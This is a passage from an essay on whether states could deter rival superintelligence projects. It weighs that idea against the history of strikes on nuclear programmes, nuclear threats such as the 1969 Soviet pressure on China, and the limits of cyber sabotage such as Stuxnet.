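More staff did not quickly produce results, either. Braut-Hegghammer (2016), in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, describes scientists who spent their days in meetings blaming one another, and a leader whom nobody dared to tell the truth. By 1987 people in the programme knew they would miss their own 1990 deadline. Progress came only after a reorganisation and purchases from abroad. Even so, she thinks Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait in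 1990. Reiter adds that by 1991 Iraqi scientists had still not solved several weapon design problems that they would have faced whichever fissile material they used. If so, Iraq's lack of a bomb that year is weak evidence that the strike worked.

Arms control specialist Jeffrey Lewis (2005), in *Osirak Revisited*, thinks the question is whether a plutonium reactor under inspection is more dangerous than a secret enrichment programme, and he would rather face the reactor. That seems right, given the evidence about French control and Iraqi incompetence. Pollack's argument still has some merit, because a delay can be decisive if something intervenes before it ends. But in this case the intervening event was Saddam's own decision to invade Kuwait, which nobody in 1981 could have counted on. Even then the coalition's bombers missed much of the hidden programme, and inspectors on the ground had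 to dismantle it.

### Syria, 2007

The clearest success is Israel's bombing of al-Kibar, in eastern Syria, in September 2007. Israel had identified a building there as a reactor that Syria was constructing in secret with North Korean help. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* reports that the reactor had not yet begun operating, that the strike damaged it heavily, and that Syria then bulldozed what was left. Syria denied that the building had been a reactor, and no public evidence has emerged that it tried to build another.

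Israel had good intelligence, and Syria's programme was easy to cripple because its main facility was in one place and Syria depended on foreigners to build it. Ramberg concludes that force can end a programme if the country lacks the scientific capacity to rebuild. But Syria was also in a civil war from 2011, which would have made a second attempt very difficult even for a government with better scientists. The bombing therefore explains why Syria had no reactor in the first few years more clearly than why it had none later.

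### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant in about 2009 and 2010. *A Fierce Domain*, a history of cyber conflict, puts the damage at nearly 1,000 of about 9,000 centrifuges. Most analysts attribute the worm to the United States and Israel, though neither has acknowledged responsibility. Its makers must have known a great deal about the plant.

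Iran replaced the machines and kept expanding. The Cato Institute's *Cyberwar Iran Won't Work. Here's Why* reports that Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, and suggests that the attacks spurred Iran to produce more. The figures cannot establish that, because a stockpile grows as long as the plant produces anything, and Iran might have expanded just as fast without the attack. A brief loss of output would also be hard to see in these figures. If a plant loses a ninth of its centrifuges for six months and the rest run normally, it loses less than 6% of a year's output.

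Jon Lindsay, a political scientist quoted in the same Cato article, concludes that Stuxnet at best slowed enrichment temporarily. Ramberg likewise thinks that cyberattacks set Iran back only months. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), Ivanka Barzashka, then a researcher at King's College London, examined the public data, including IAEA reports, and found the evidence of serious damage circumstantial and inconclusive. She argues that the 2009 version of the worm was neither very effective nor well timed. Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013) summarises her reasons for thinking that Iran may have gained: the attack revealed weaknesses that Iran could then fix, and after the worm's discovery Iran installed more centrifuges and enriched uranium to higher levels.

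Barzashka's argument that Stuxnet did less damage than claimed is stronger than her argument that it helped Iran. Iran's enrichment increased after the attack, but the attack may not have caused the increase. She also argues, in a passage quoted in Datamation's *Stuxnet May Have Strengthened Iran's Nuclear Capabilities*, that Iran's potential grew "while the world thought its nuclear programme had been set back". Governments that overestimate the effect of their own sabotage may relax too early, and Braut-Hegghammer warns of the same false sense of security after air strikes.

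In an article in *International Security*, Rebecca Slayton, who studies technology and security at Cornell University, estimated that Stuxnet very probably cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran to defend against it and repair the damage. This runs against the common belief that cyberattacks are cheap and defence is expensive. But she also estimated that each side valued its goal at about a hundred times its costs. At that ratio, a government would hardly hesitate over the cost of such an operation, so the expense does not make the threat empty. Stuxnet disappointed the attackers because it caused so little delay.

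### Killings and explosions in Iran, 2010–2021

Between 2010 and 2012, assassins killed four Iranians linked to nuclear or related military research. A fifth target, Fereydoon Abbasi, survived an attack and within months became head of Iran's atomic energy organisation. Iran blamed Israel. The planners evidently knew the victims' names and movements, but Ramberg thought in 2012 that the killings had made no material difference to the programme, just as earlier killings had made none in Iraq. Iran had enough trained people to replace those it lost. Outsiders cannot easily measure whether fear drove others away from the work.

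In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western and Israeli intelligence agencies regarded as the former head of Iran's weapons research. Less than a week later the Iranian parliament passed a law requiring the country to enrich uranium to 20% and to cut the IAEA's access if sanctions continued. Iran began enriching to 20% in January 2021.

Two explosions at Natanz did more physical damage. The first, in July 2020, wrecked a building where Iran assembled advanced centrifuges. Iranian officials admitted that the damage would slow production, and later announced a replacement inside a nearby mountain. The second, in April 2021, cut power to the underground enrichment plant and damaged many centrifuges. Intelligence officials told reporters that Iran would need at least nine months to restore production there. Within a week, Iran had started enriching uranium to 60% with machines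 elsewhere on the site. This was its highest level yet, and a short technical step from the roughly 90% used in weapons.

Iran had other motives for enriching uranium to 60%. The United States had abandoned the 2015 nuclear agreement three years earlier, and Iran was negotiating over its revival, so more highly enriched uranium gave it leverage. But Iranian leaders presented 60% enrichment as a response to the sabotage. The attack therefore gave Iran an occasion to enrich some uranium further, even though it reduced how much Iran could enrich. The material Iran began making that week became the main worry four years later.

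### The strikes of June 2025 and their aftermath

On 13 June 2025 Israel began a twelve-day air campaign against Iran, and the United States joined it. The attackers had unusually good information about Iran's declared plants, which inspectors had visited for years. The IAEA estimated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60% on the day the bombing started. By the agency's usual measure, that would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

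The campaign destroyed or badly damaged all but one of Iran's enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). It did far more damage to Iran's enrichment capacity than Stuxnet or the explosions at Natanz. The exception is a plant at Isfahan that Iran declared to the IAEA only on 12 June, the day before the attack. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel network that was among the targets, but inspectors have never seen the plant.

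A leaked early American intelligence assessment put the delay at a few months, while the Pentagon soon afterwards spoke of up to two years. These estimates then became almost impossible to check. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA and has kept inspectors out of every site that Israel and the United States bombed. A new war that began on 28 February 2026 brought further strikes on nuclear facilities, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports. By September the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, was warning that inspectors had had virtually no access to Iranian nuclear facilities for six months, according to Israel National News' *IAEA* (2026).

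The most serious gap in inspectors' knowledge concerns Iran's uranium. In a report of 1 September 2026, the IAEA could not establish the stockpile's current size, composition or location, and its figure of 440.9 kilograms still dated from the first day of the 2025 war (EconoTimes, *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified*, 2026). In November the agency said it did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it held any nuclear material (The Jerusalem Post, *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant*). The United States, Britain, France and Germany demanded that Iran let the inspectors back in.

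The strikes probably destroyed years of Iranian investment in centrifuges and left outsiders less certain about Iran's most dangerous material, though American and Israeli intelligence services may know more than the IAEA does. Ramberg warned in 2012 that attackers who could not get inspectors into Iran afterwards would have to be ready to bomb it again, perhaps several times. A second round of strikes came about eight months after the first.

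### Sixteen attacks compared

People can dispute what would have happened without any single attack, so the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann looked for a pattern across 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. They counted only state-sanctioned uses of force meant to delay a country's acquisition of nuclear weapons, and asked whether each attack had caused a delay. They analysed peacetime raids separately from raids during a war between the attacker and the target.

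The peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme only modestly. The wartime attacks achieved less, because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important facilities were. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, give the 1991 Gulf War as an example of poor intelligence. They add that a strike can have the indirect benefit of making foreign suppliers unwilling to help, as when France refused to assist Iraq after the attack on Osirak.

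The peacetime result rests on only two Israeli raids, on Osirak and al-Kibar, and historians still dispute the effect of one of them. States also tend to attack when they expect to succeed, so an attack on a typical programme might achieve less.

Kreps and Fuhrmann found that the strikes that delayed proliferation came well before the target was close to a bomb, which is also when an attack is hardest to justify under international law. A state that wanted to sabotage an AI project would face the same tension, because it would gain more by attacking early but have less evidence to justify the attack.

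In 2012 the two authors doubted that a strike on Iran would work, because Iran had spread its facilities across several sites, might have secret ones, and had the expertise to rebuild. They also thought an attack was less likely than the press implied, because Iran and Israel had never fought a direct war. The two countries exchanged missile and air strikes in 2024, before the June 2025 campaign. That sequence fits the authors' finding that violent conflict usually precedes attacks on nuclear facilities.

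Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief suggests why the results differed between targets. A state with only the beginnings of a programme may find rebuilding too expensive. A state partway there may give up or become more determined. A state that has mastered the technology can rebuild faster, and has more people with a stake in doing so. Syria, Iraq and Iran fit these descriptions fairly well, although she already knew the outcomes in Syria and Iraq when she wrote. The United States and China, with their large AI industries, would resemble Iran more than Syria.

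### Targets that could not answer in kind

Most of these attacks caused some delay, from a few months at Vemork in 1943 to an apparently permanent halt in Syria. When the delay lasted, the target had usually lost something it could not replace by itself, such as Norwegian heavy water or a North Korean reactor. Targets with their own experts and a strong reason to continue rebuilt, dispersed or hid the work.

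Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks on nuclear programmes since 1941, all against states without nuclear weapons. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme during the Cold War but never did.

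## Has the mere threat of attack stopped a weapons programme?

Whenever a state attacks a nuclear programme, either fear of attack has failed to stop the programme or the attacker has given no warning. Evidence of deterrence therefore has to come from cases where no attack happened. A threat counts as having stopped a programme only if the target knew of the threat, gave something up afterwards, and had no better reason to do so.

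Hendrycks and colleagues mention Bertrand Russell's proposal for preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American thinking in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear programme, as precedents for the fear they expect superintelligence to cause. Washington did not tell either country to stop or be attacked.

### The Soviet Union, 1945–1949

The United States was the only nuclear power for four years after Hiroshima, and some of its officers wanted to attack before another country built the bomb. In 1947 the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini argued that offensive measures would be the only generally effective defence against an atomic attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff sent its report to President Truman and marked the passages on preventive war for him (Gentile 2000, *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*). In 1950 General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War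 College, recommended preventive war in an interview and lost his post.

Preventive war never became policy. Truman later wrote that it was foolish to think war could stop war. Gentile points to an American ideal of not striking first, and to doubts about what would justify an attack. The military prospects were also discouraging. A 1949 study for the Joint Chiefs estimated that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry but do little to break the public's will. Planners also expected the Soviet army to overrun much of Western Europe.

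The American nuclear monopoly gave Stalin a reason to hurry. He ordered a crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima, and it produced a bomb in August 1949.

In the late 1940s Russell, a philosopher better known for his pacifism, mainly argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. He later said he had hoped the Russians would give way, but that nobody should make such a threat without being ready to have the bluff called. No government took up the idea, so nobody knows what Stalin would have done.

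### China, 1963–1964

China began its nuclear programme while under threat. Mao Zedong authorised it in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands in the Taiwan Strait. American nuclear deployments on Taiwan later in the decade strengthened his resolve. A State Department study of October 1963, quoted by the National Security Archive, recognised that a bomb would help China deter attacks on its territory.

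Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, use declassified documents to reconstruct the American debate over attacking China's nuclear programme. President Kennedy was worried enough to muse about sending an "anonymous airplane" to destroy the Chinese facilities. In 1963 his officials tried to interest the Soviet Union in joint action, but Khrushchev rebuffed them.

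In April 1964 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, finished a top-secret study of the options, which ranged from an open American air attack to covert raids by commandos from Taiwan. He warned that the United States might not have found every facility, and that China would rebuild within perhaps four or five years of an attack, probably underground. He also warned that China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases, and that an unprovoked attack would badly damage American foreign relations.

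He was right to worry about the intelligence. In August 1964 the CIA still expected no test before the end of the year, because it assumed China was building a plutonium bomb and lacked the plutonium. But the device China exploded on 16 October used uranium. Johnson himself had thought China might never be able to complete its main enrichment plant, which was already producing weapons material.

A month before the test, President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers had decided to let it happen rather than attack without provocation. The president was facing an election and wanted to avoid a war with China. The Soviet Union again showed no interest in helping. He also had reason to think a Chinese bomb would be tolerable. Robert Johnson had argued that it would not change the real balance of power in Asia, because American forces could devastate China while China could not reach the United States.

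A government that expected its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage could not reassure itself in this way, so American restraint in 1964 is weak evidence that a state would refrain from attacking a superintelligence project.

In September 1964 William Bundy, an assistant secretary of state, suggested that a speech by the secretary of state might raise the possibility of preventive action against China's nuclear programme. Robert Johnson objected that a warning could help China foil an attack, give it a justification for its weapons, and stir fears of war abroad. States that relied on MAIM would have to accept these risks, because a threat cannot deter a rival that does not know about it.

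### The Soviet threat to China, 1969

Five years later the Soviet Union did threaten China's nuclear facilities. In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet guards on a disputed river island. Moscow responded with force, offered talks, and hinted at nuclear attack in its newspapers and broadcasts. China dismissed the hints at first but believed them by late August, according to Gerson's *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (2010).

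He gives two reasons for the change. First, a large Soviet ambush on 13 August surprised Mao. Second, Soviet officials had been asking foreign governments, including the American one, how they would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites. On 27 August, CIA director Richard Helms told the press about the approaches to other governments. The Chinese leaders probably reasoned that if Washington took the enquiries seriously enough to publicise them, the danger was real.

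China immediately began preparing for war, and within weeks it agreed to talks about the border. Gerson calls this a rare success for nuclear compellence, the use of nuclear threats to make a state act against its will. But the Soviet demand concerned the border, and China kept its nuclear programme. In late September it tested two nuclear weapons, one of them a hydrogen bomb. In October its leaders left Beijing, fearing that the talks were cover for a surprise attack, and put their nuclear forces on full alert.

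Gerson finds no evidence that Moscow ever seriously contemplated a nuclear strike, though it may have considered a conventional one more seriously. The CIA judged that the Soviet Union could not be sure of destroying every Chinese weapon and would have to expect a long conventional war. China had fewer than ten medium-range missiles, all vulnerable, and relied mainly on its huge army to deter an attack. Premier Zhou Enlai told his Soviet counterpart that if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear bases, China would consider itself at war and fight to the bitter end.

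This is the best historical evidence that one nuclear power can credibly threaten another's strategic programme. It also shows how little such a threat may achieve. The Soviet Union got talks, which required little of China and could be abandoned by China at any time. Giving up the bomb would have left China more exposed to the country threatening it.

### North Korea, Libya and Iran

Weaker states should be easier to frighten, but some can retaliate severely enough to discourage an attack. In 1994 the United States considered attacking North Korea to stop its nuclear programme, after inspectors found irregularities and the country announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. William Perry, then secretary of defense, later wrote that officials "were prepared to risk a war to stop it", as Fuhrmann reports. They held back partly because they thought a war would be too destructive,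 since North Korean artillery could reach Seoul.

In October 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production under inspection, in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors. The freeze lasted until late 2002, longer than the delays caused by most of the attacks described earlier, and North Korea first tested a bomb in 2006. Fear of attack may have contributed to the agreement, but so did the generous terms. The danger of war also put pressure on the United States to settle.

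Libya announced in December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and it let American and British experts remove the equipment. Members of the Bush administration credited the invasion of Iraq that March. The timing supports them, because Libya approached British intelligence just as the invasion was about to begin. However, Libyan officials had been negotiating secretly with the United States since 1999 because they badly wanted to end the country's isolation and have sanctions lifted. In October 2003 the United States and its allies intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which made the nuclear programme difficult to deny. Libya also had little to lose by giving up the nuclear programme, since it had never come close to a working enrichment plant.

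Eight years later, NATO aircraft helped Libyan rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, who was killed. North Korea publicly cited his fate as a reason to keep its weapons. A threat works better when the target believes that giving in will make it safe, and Gaddafi's overthrow made that harder to believe.

In a 2007 estimate, American intelligence agencies concluded with "high confidence" that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons work in 2003, while continuing to develop enrichment. They attributed the halt mainly to international scrutiny and pressure after the exposure of Iran's secret facilities. American troops had just overthrown the government of neighbouring Iraq, so fear of invasion was plausibly part of that pressure. But the invasion also removed Saddam Hussein, the enemy who had given Iran one of its strongest reasons to want a bomb.

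Iran may also have heeded a more precise threat. In September 2012 Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, told the United Nations that Iran must not accumulate enough 20%-enriched uranium to make a bomb once it was enriched further. Inspectors regularly measured the stockpile, and Iran kept it below that level by converting some of the material for use as reactor fuel. The conversion had begun before the speech, so Netanyahu may have had little influence on it. Even if his threat did help limit the stockpile, Iran continued to install centrifuges, and Israel attacked in 2025.

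In all three countries, the threat came with some other inducement or pressure. North Korea and Iran also kept much of what they had built. This partial restraint is close to what Hendrycks and Khoja want from MAIM.

### When the pressure came from an ally

South Korea and Taiwan gave up their weapons programmes under pressure from the United States, which was protecting them. South Korea began working towards a bomb in the early 1970s, when it doubted that American troops would stay, and arranged to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. The United States warned that the purchase would endanger the two countries' whole relationship, including American help with civilian nuclear power. South Korea cancelled the purchase in 1976.

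Taiwan started its programme after China's 1964 nuclear test. It gave way to similar American pressure in the 1970s but kept some of the work going. In 1988, after a senior nuclear scientist who was a CIA informant left for the United States, Washington made Taiwan shut down its main research reactor.

The United States did not need to threaten either country with bombing, because both relied on it for defence and nuclear supplies. It could threaten to withdraw that support, and promise continued protection if they complied. Neither the United States nor China has this kind of leverage over the other. A rival can offer not to attack, but its promise of protection is much less believable than an ally's.

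### What makes an attack more likely

Whether a government fears attack depends partly on when other governments are willing to attack. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) studied this in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, using every case they could identify between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. Besides actual attacks, Fuhrmann's later survey describes about ten pairs of countries in which one state, or some of its leading figures, considered a strike that never took place.

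Fuhrmann and Kreps found that a state was more likely to attack or consider attacking if it had fought the target before, if the target was highly autocratic, or if their foreign policy interests diverged. Fox and colleagues reran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code and got the same estimate for past violent conflict. Their result confirms the calculation but not the judgements about which plans were serious.

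In an earlier version of the paper, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) concluded that fear of retaliation or international condemnation does not deter states from attacking nuclear programmes. This is surprising, because such fears clearly influenced the Americans in 1964 and 1994. In the 1980s Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, approved a raid on a Pakistani enrichment plant but called it off at the last minute, and Indian officials feared international condemnation. The disagreement may come from how Fuhrmann and Kreps counted cases. If they counted serious consideration of an attack as well as actual attacks, their data would group governments that called off a raid out of fear with governments that went ahead.

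Their finding that states will accept serious consequences to stop a grave threat supports MAIM. Their finding about autocracies is less helpful. Fuhrmann notes that all the strikes on states without nuclear weapons hit undemocratic countries. That record makes an American attack on a Chinese project easier to imagine than the reverse, but MAIM requires both countries to fear attack. The record is only limited evidence against Chinese action, however, because autocracies have also planned or attempted attacks on democracies. Egypt planned to destroy Israel's main nuclear facility in 1967, and Iraq fired missiles at it in 1991 but missed.

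### The successes that leave no record

A list of nuclear programmes is a biased sample for judging deterrence. Suppose 40 governments want a bomb. Twenty never start a programme because they fear attack. The other 20 start one, and two of them later stop for the same reason. A historian who looked only at actual programmes would find that threats had worked in two cases out of 20, or 10%. The true figure would be 22 out of 40, or 55%.

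Governments rarely admit that a threat made them stop, and may credit diplomacy or their own judgement instead, so some successes may go unrecorded. But a country without a known weapons programme wasn't necessarily deterred by a threat. Many governments never tried to build a bomb because they lacked the money, expertise or desire, or because an ally protected them. Others may appear to have stopped when they have only hidden the work better, as Iraq did after the attack on its Osirak reactor.

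Nuclear programmes that never began matter less for AI, because the United States and China already have large AI industries. A threat would have to make them stop partway and give up something far more valuable than Libya's unused centrifuges. It is hard to find a nuclear programme that had made real progress and then ended because of a threat of attack alone.

### Two rivals that can both strike back

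The Soviet threat against China in 1969 is the nearest precedent for a dispute between two nuclear powers, but the Soviet arsenal was vastly larger than China's. Today the United States and China each have at least hundreds of nuclear weapons. Either would have more to fear from attacking the other than the Soviet Union did, and the target would have less reason to give in than China had.

India and Pakistan in the 1980s are a closer match in another respect, because each could attack the other's nuclear facilities. While India was planning its raid, Pakistan considered strikes on Indian installations. Because both were vulnerable, the two governments signed an agreement in December 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. Both continued their programmes, and both tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

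A supporter of MAIM could reply that India and Pakistan could each tolerate the other's bomb because each expected to have its own. If the winner of an AI race could dominate the loser permanently, neither side could safely promise to leave the other's project alone. This difference makes sabotage more likely than the nuclear record suggests, though it also adds to the temptation to race.

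## Can secret cyber capabilities deter anyone?

In 1969 China knew that the Soviet Union had bombers and missiles that could reach its nuclear sites, so it only had to judge whether Moscow would use them. A government threatened with cyber sabotage must also judge whether the attacker is able to carry it out. This is a serious problem for MAIM because covert cyber operations, which break into computers to disrupt or damage something, are among the milder steps on its escalation ladder and so among the first a state would try.

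A cyber operation depends on a weakness that the target has overlooked. If the attacker describes the weakness in enough detail to be convincing, the target can repair it, but without any details the target cannot tell the threat from a bluff. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) calls this the cyber commitment problem. Defenders patched the flaws that Stuxnet used within weeks of its discovery, although the worm had taken years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

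Unlike cyber capabilities, nuclear weapons lose little of their effectiveness when revealed, because knowing about a missile does little to help anyone stop it. So Soviet leaders paraded missiles through Red Square and let satellites photograph their bases. Gartzke and Lindsay conclude that cyber operations are more useful for winning conflicts than for warning adversaries.

Suppose that in a crisis between two nuclear powers, one has secretly disabled part of the other's nuclear command system. It cannot reveal this without losing the advantage, so the victim keeps relying on a deterrent that no longer works, and may stand firm when it would otherwise have compromised. Something similar could happen in an AI race. If China had secret access to an American project and could stop it at will, the United States would still race as though China could not, so the capability would not deter it,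 even if the sabotage itself might succeed.

Gartzke and Lindsay accept that a general reputation for skill may discourage rivals. The United States probably gained some of this reputation from the exposure of Stuxnet and from Edward Snowden's leaks, although its officials wanted neither. Hendrycks and Khoja could build on this point, since they argue that security at most AI laboratories is remarkably lax. A government that agrees does not need a demonstration to believe that a capable rival could get in, but it also has a reason to improve security at its laboratories.

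### What to show and what to hide

States have had to decide whether to reveal other secret capabilities. In the 1960s the United States was good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept quiet about it, fearing that the Soviet Union would make them harder to find. After a spy ring gave the secret away, the Soviet Union did so, and the United States needed years to recover part of its tracking ability. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, suggest that the decision to reveal such a capability should depend on how hard it would be to replace and how easily the adversary could counter it.

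In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air defence communications. The ability to intercept them was useful but not unique, and changing procedures would have been expensive for the Soviet Union. The summary of Green and Long's later article, *Conceal or Reveal?*, describes the same pattern, in which states are more likely to signal a capability they can duplicate when they doubt the adversary can respond.

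A state can also reveal what a capability does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that stealth aircraft were real, and apparently fed it false information about the technology. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet countermeasure.

These tests favour a saboteur with several independent methods. Suppose that each method has a 50% chance of stopping an AI project. A state with only one method has none left if it reveals that method and the target fixes the weakness. A state with five has about a 97% chance that at least one will work, and still has about a 94% chance after giving one up. The 94% figure is optimistic, because a target that finds one weakness will probably look for others. Still, the calculation suggests that only a state with spare methods could give a convincing demonstration and remain a threat.

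Partial disclosure can also make a rival waste money. In *Selective Disclosure*, Thomas Mahnken describes revealing just enough that the rival spends money on countermeasures to a threat it only partly understands. This would help Hendrycks and Khoja's case for MAIM, since they count the cost of fortification in its favour, though some of the money might buy defences that work.

### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

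A recent case shows how much a vague disclosure can achieve. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic published a joint statement with OpenAI (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government but withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They wrote that the public faced no immediate threat and that the weaknesses did not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

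Outsiders could not check any of this. The day before, Christopher Soghoian had complained in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that the government would not say which encryption was weak, and that the experts who knew were, as he understood it, sworn to secrecy. Many people took the warnings seriously anyway. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrencies plunged and shares in cybersecurity companies soared, though rumours of a still bigger mathematical breakthrough had already unsettled investors.

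The companies had government support, and each made the other's discovery more believable. They also moved up the switch to the newer standards in their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, which a bluffer would be less likely to do. Silence also had little point by Green and Long's tests, because if two laboratories had found such weaknesses independently, a foreign one might too.

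The companies, however, wanted to prompt repairs, which a saboteur would want to prevent. Although the announcement didn't include a method, it identified which standards to adopt, and once everyone adopts them, the weaknesses will be much less useful. A government that convinced its rival that it could disrupt an AI project would risk prompting the rival to make similar repairs. Anthropic had been more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a simplified version of a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

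### Nye's four routes

Threatening a secret cyberattack is only one way to discourage hostile acts. In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), the political scientist Joseph Nye distinguished four: punishment, denial, entanglement and norms. He was writing about preventing cyberattacks, so his scheme applies most directly to discouraging a state from sabotaging an AI project, though some of it also applies to discouraging a state from building one.

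Punishment does not have to involve computers. In 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese officers for stealing commercial secrets, and in 2015 it signalled that it might impose sanctions. That September President Xi accepted a distinction between commercial theft and other spying, which he had previously rejected, and agreed that neither government would support such theft for economic advantage. Nye thinks the threat changed China's stated policy and perhaps its behaviour. Because everyone knew what American sanctions could do, the United States could threaten them without revealing a secret. A state could likewise threaten sanctions against a rival that raced for superintelligence. If it wanted to punish saboteurs instead, it would first have to identify them.

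Nye uses "denial" to mean defence, in which good security and quick recovery make an attack look futile. Under MAIM, it is the saboteur who denies a rival its goal, so stronger security would weaken deterrence, though perhaps not equally for every saboteur. Nye expects basic precautions to stop most unsophisticated attackers, but he expects a major power's intelligence agency to get through most defences. If he is right, AI companies could protect themselves from criminals and weak states while remaining vulnerable to the governments whose threats MAIM relies on.

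Entanglement means that an attack would also hurt the attacker. In 2009 the Chinese military urged the government to sell dollar holdings to punish the United States for arming Taiwan. The central bank pointed out how much this would cost China, and the government sided with the bank. Sabotaging a large commercial AI provider could disrupt businesses in many countries, perhaps including the saboteur's own. That gives a state a good reason to leave an ordinary AI service alone, but a much weaker one if it fears it will be subjugated unless it attacks. Nye also notes that trade did not stop Japan from attacking Pearl Harbor, in part because an American embargo had made Japan fear economic strangulation.

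Norms can discourage attacks because breaking them damages the attacker's reputation. Nye thinks states will find it easier to agree on forbidden targets than on forbidden software, since the same program can be harmless or harmful. The United States has proposed that no state should damage another's critical infrastructure in peacetime, and in 2015 a UN expert group supported restraint towards some civilian targets. If governments came to see data centres as civilian infrastructure, this norm would discourage sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja argue instead that as officials grasp what superintelligence could do, more of them will accept disruption as self-defence, much as mutual assured destruction became normal after sounding absurd in 1930. So far, the norm that would protect data centres has more diplomatic support.

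### Speed, intensity and control

Even a state that everyone believes is skilled may struggle to do what MAIM requires. Lennart Maschmeyer argues in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) that cyber operations face a trade-off between speed, intensity and control. Speed is how soon an operation takes effect after it starts. Intensity depends on how badly the operation harms each target and how many targets it reaches. Control is the attacker's hold over the system it has entered and over the consequences.

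Improving an attack's speed, effect or control usually makes the others worse. An attacker in a hurry learns less about the target and makes more mistakes. An attacker who wants a larger effect needs wider access, so more people might notice. An attacker who wants to avoid unintended damage needs more time and usually has to accept a smaller effect.

Maschmeyer tested the theory on five disruptive operations in Ukraine, all of which he attributes to groups sponsored by Russia.

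| Operation | Time needed | What happened | Strategic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Staff restored the systems within 20 hours, before the vote | Negligible |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | About 230,000 people lost power for up to 6 hours | Negligible |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Engineers ended the disruption within 75 minutes | Negligible |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Malware destroyed data on a large scale and spread beyond its targets | Measurable |
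| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Small, contained disruption | Negligible |

The only operation with a measurable strategic effect also got out of control. Five operations in one conflict are a small sample, but the conditions should have favoured cyber operations, since a leading cyber state was attacking a much weaker neighbour.

Sabotage under MAIM might need to be both intense enough to stop a very large project and controlled enough not to look like the start of a war. It would also have to be fast if a rival had already crossed the red line. Maschmeyer (2022) writes that cyber operations tend to become less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and more urgent, and few goals seem more important or urgent than stopping a rival's superintelligence.

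Jason Healey (2022) objects that the theory leaves out several key factors and so underrates cyber operations. An article in War on the Rocks argues that US Cyber Command is slow because it was built for patient intelligence work, and that reform could speed it up. A state can also prepare in advance, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect military cyber commands to do. The attackers behind Ukraine's 2015 blackout spent most of the preceding 19 months gaining access and learning how the systems worked, and the final attack took hours. But an intruder who waits may be found. The Ukrainian power companies detected the intrusion months before the blackout and did nothing, but an attacker should not count on other targets doing the same.

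### A standoff or constant friction?

Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett doubt that deterrence is the right framework for cyber conflict. They argue that networks keep states in constant contact and that weaknesses keep appearing on all sides, so a state that holds back and waits for its threats to work loses the initiative to rivals who exploit those weaknesses every day. They conclude that states compete through continuous intrusions, most of them too small to provoke a war, whose gains add up. Harknett challenged Nye directly in their published exchange, *Correspondence* (2017). The following year, US Cyber Command adopted a doctrine of "persistent engagement", which means contesting hostile activity continuously instead of waiting to respond to an attack.

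Applied to AI, this theory predicts steady friction, with governments stealing models and research, causing occasional minor disruptions, and expelling each other's intruders while all the programmes continue. The two sides in Abecassis's tabletop exercises behaved much like this. States already do this in other fields. In October 2026, for example, the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, joined the FBI and others in issuing an advisory about hackers linked to the Chinese government who were targeting sensitive data.

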